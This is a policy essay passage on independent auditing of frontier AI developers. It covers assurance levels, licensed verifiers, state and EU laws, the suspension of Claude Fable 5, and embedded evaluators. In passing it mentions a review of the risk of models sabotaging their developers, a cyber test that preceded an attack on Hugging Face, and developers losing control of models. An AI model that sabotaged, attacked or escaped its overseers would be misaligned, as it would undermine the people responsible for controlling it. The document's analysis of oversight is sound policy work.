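Brundage runs AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for outside audits of AI companies. In January 2026, he and his colleagues proposed four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs), which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions. The levels don't rate how safe the company is, so an audit at a high level could still find that its safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and access | What it could catch | What it could still miss | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 |
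|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with classifiers on and off, and some internal documents | Obvious dangerous abilities and basic safeguard failures | Gaps between the documents and what staff actually do | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's internals, log samples, full safety cases and staff interviews | Negligence, and favorable test results that the company picked selectively | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample | Early to mid-2026 |
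| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, or tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade detection | Possibly late 2027 |

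The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 were based on the assumption that heavy investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

Whether an audit would have caught Anthropic's eleven-month classifier failure depends on the audit's level. An AAL-1 auditor checking the public product would have found the classifiers running, because they were off only for contractors, and could have passed the product in good faith. An AAL-2 auditor might have found the fault if the log samples included contractors' accounts. Continuous monitoring at AAL-3 should have caught it early. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor checks the most visible system and readers assume that the rest are like it. The earlier sample certificate, which requires monthly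 checks on every type of account, would therefore need at least AAL-2.

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access ordinary users have. Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing work at AAL-1, including METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The outside investigations at OpenAI in 2026 are hard to classify. Wijk and colleagues saw internal records that an AAL-1 auditor might not get, but they had only six days and didn't confirm OpenAI's repairs. METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks testing OpenAI's safety systems, which is also typical of AAL-1. METR's agreement to assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run could come closer to AAL-2 if the work lasts months and METR can see how staff make decisions.

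Several of the people who proposed these levels have an interest in audits because they work for organizations that could carry them out, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. These ties are a reason to look closely at the paper's preference for private-sector auditors, though they don't make the levels less useful as definitions.

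### Licensed private verifiers

Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, wants the government to license private *independent verification organizations*. Elected officials would decide what outcomes AI systems must achieve, and the licensed organizations would judge whether a system achieves them. Certification would be voluntary, and developers that obtained it would get partial protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to deliver the outcomes could lose its license.

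Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that this would "insulate the facts" from politics. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar system in 2023. In their version, a private regulator could also impose meaningful penalties on the developers it oversees. Under both plans, the government would keep the political choice of how much safety to demand, and specialists would do the measurement and compete to find better methods.

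Brundage and colleagues also favor private auditors under public supervision, because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts or to match the industry's pace. They add that private auditing keeps any single institution from controlling all oversight of AI.

The policy researcher Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, thinks the plan would repeat the failure of the credit-rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundles. If an analyst refused to give a bundle the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government approval, as Fathom's verifiers would. But the penalties for bad ratings took about a decade to arrive and were never large enough to threaten an agency's survival, while a strict agency would have lost customers immediately.

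Scholl adds that customers may not correct the problem. Someone buying a building wants strict fire rules because their own building could burn down, but a company buying an AI service might prefer one with a lenient verifier because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

A verifier could make more money by being lenient, even if leniency might destroy its business. Suppose the business is worth $50 million, and being strict gives it a 50% chance of losing a client that pays $1 million a year. Strictness then costs it an expected $500,000 a year. If leniency carries a 1-in-200 chance each year of a disaster that destroys the business, leniency costs it an expected $250,000 a year, half as much as strictness.

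AI could be worse than finance in one respect, because the disasters that certificates are meant to prevent may be so rare that no verifier ever faces consequences for a bad judgment. But a regulator could test verifiers without waiting for a disaster by giving them a system with planted flaws, as Rahaman and colleagues did with their online shop. If a lenient verifier had a 20% chance each year of being exposed by such tests and losing its license, leniency would cost it an expected $10 million a year. Tests like these would make Fathom's plan much stronger.

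### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A regulator could also assign auditors at random, so that developers couldn't shop for a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the verifiers' methods. The objection applies to a pure lottery, but a regulator could give more work to auditors that found more of the planted flaws, so that they competed on accuracy instead of on pleasing developers. Developers could pay into a common fund, so that none could withhold an auditor's fee. Brundage and colleagues already require that someone other than the audited company pay for AAL-3 audits.

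Someone also has to inspect the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron scandal to oversee financial auditors. The new body could set standards, examine completed audits and revoke an auditor's accreditation. It would also need penalties large enough to matter to auditors. As an example of a penalty that was too small, Scholl cites the $745,000 fine for the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed.

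Liability could make developers and auditors more careful, since they would pay for harm they could have prevented. However, a catastrophe could cost far more than either of them owns, and a court would first have to establish that the model contributed to it. The partial protection from lawsuits that Fathom proposes would also weaken this incentive when a certificate was wrong. Protecting only developers that had disclosed everything they knew would reduce that problem. Insurers could also demand audits, as Brundage expects, but an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit.

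Government examiners don't need to please clients, but they may lack expertise, and political leaders can pressure them. A compromise is to use federally funded research centers, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. The Federation of American Scientists proposes them as assessors because they already have secure facilities and relevant experience. Their contracts also restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. Cleared government agencies would still make the final decision.

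### What the laws check

Existing laws mostly require companies to disclose and follow their own policies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it and report critical safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law leaves companies to design their own risk management and relies on government bodies to verify their claims. A developer with a weak framework can therefore comply fully, and the law doesn't require any company to hire an outside auditor.

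Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual outside audits from 2028, which should make it harder for a company to ignore its own policy. But if the auditors only compare a company's conduct with that policy, they won't learn whether the safeguards work.

| Law or code | Main requirement | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
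| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents | Disclosure, and compliance with the company's own policy |
| New York, RAISE Act, mostly in effect from January 1, 2027 | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Disclosure, and compliance with the company's own policy |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, with annual outside audits from 2028 | Mainly compliance with the company's own policy |
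| California, SB 813, as proposed in 2025 | State-approved private bodies could certify models, with some legal protection for developers | Whatever the approved body's standard covers, which could include whether safeguards work |
| California, AB 1405, as proposed in 2025 | AI auditors would enroll with the state and follow rules of conduct | The auditors, not the models |
| EU, Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Assess the most serious risks, test the protections and, with exceptions, use independent evaluators | Disclosure, compliance and, in part, whether safeguards work |

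SB 813 was the closest of these bills to Fathom's plan. AB 1405 would make it easier to hold auditors responsible for bad work, but it wouldn't require any developer to hire one.

The European code calls for the most evidence about the safeguards themselves. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. A company can go without independent evaluators in some cases, such as when its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or when it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The company also proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so even a good evaluation may measure the safeguards against a standard the developer chose.

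A plan that California Governor Gavin Newsom presented in November 2026 would extend disclosure to cases in which developers lose control of a model. The L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the plan also addresses whether auditors assess risk accurately or perform "regulatory theater".

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government has already judged a model without a published standard. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of advanced models. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the process is voluntary and that the order expressly doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

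Later that month, the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable because of security fears, according to Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *What Should Be Done*. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of American companies. Ball calls the result a licensing system in practice and argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

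Ball used to work in the White House and now works at OpenAI, which had a commercial interest in the outcome, though he says the views are his own. His essay is commentary, so it is weaker evidence than an official account would be. If he is right about the events, the suspension must have relied on some authority outside the order's testing process, or on Anthropic's cooperation. Fable 5 was in use again by August, when Anthropic loosened its biology filter.

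The government may have had good reasons to act, and Ball considers the security concerns legitimate. But without a published standard, Anthropic couldn't know what to fix, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the model later became safer or officials changed their minds. Delay is also expensive, because developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months after release. Ball also argues that developers can improve safeguards only by learning from real users, which they can't do while the model is unavailable. That argument is stronger for reducing false alarms than for stopping weapons development, where a serious mistake made while developers are still learning could be irreversible.

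*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the process were confidential. The White House completed the testing framework that month but had not released it by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass. The government could still publish what hazard it tests for, how it tests, and why it made each decision without helping attackers.

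A bill introduced in November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would make review mandatory. The National Security Agency (NSA) would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before release. If the NSA missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would prevent open-ended delays, but an understaffed agency could miss deadlines and leave dangerous models unreviewed before release. Gottheimer thinks private testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

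### Voluntary auditors and embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump on AI safety. It provides for internal and external auditors, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary. An external auditor could still find problems that a company had missed, but nobody can use the accord to force a company to give an auditor access or act on the auditor's findings.

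Two weeks earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had asked the Senate for more in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The groups called for binding government safety standards and mandatory, independent audits.

Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September to accept *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company while it develops its models. Amodei first proposed this in an essay that month and returned to it in a second one. Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* reports that he wants the evaluators to judge independently whether a company's safety practices are adequate. The evaluators could come from the government or from licensed private organizations, and he suggests modeling the law on bank supervision.

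Embedded evaluators could see decisions that a later audit might miss. When OpenAI's staff let the cyber test continue after the alert of June 27, an embedded evaluator could have objected two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The objection would have mattered only if the evaluator could stop the test or report directly to someone who could. Bank supervisors have a legal right to be on site, but a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation to evaluators, so legislation would make the pledges much stronger. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to share their assumptions, so regular rotation would help them stay independent.

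*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) would put federal examiners inside the companies instead. The document names no author or issuing organization. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazards, along with the safeguards each level requires. Examiners with full access to models and facilities would then test whether the safeguards match the risk and protect the model from theft and misuse. For high-risk military and intelligence uses, companies that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings could face civil liability.

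A published scale would fix the main problem in the Fable case, because companies would know the requirements in advance. The document compares its scale to biosafety levels, but the earlier comparison showed that their record is weaker evidence than the document suggests. Applying the scale would also require far more technical staff than the government seems to have. Ball reports that the administration hired an experienced researcher to run CAISI, its main civilian testing center, and dismissed him within days. Agencies could start by placing a few examiners at the companies whose models are closest to the highest hazard level, and bring in specialists from the federally funded research centers.

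Other countries are considering legal rights of access. Australia announced in November that it would require frontier developers to allow independent evaluation, with a new regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government hasn't yet published a draft law, a starting date or the thresholds that would determine which companies the law covers.

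Britain has experienced testers but lacks the legal powers. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute isn't trying to impose requirements on developers, though the best practice it develops could later inform formal standards. The parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) lists the gaps in British law, including the lack of any statutory power to get access to models, any independent verification of companies' safety claims, and any power to stop dangerous systems. With a right of access, AISI could test a model even if its developer didn't want it tested, which matters most if the companies with the weakest safeguards are also the least willing to invite testers.
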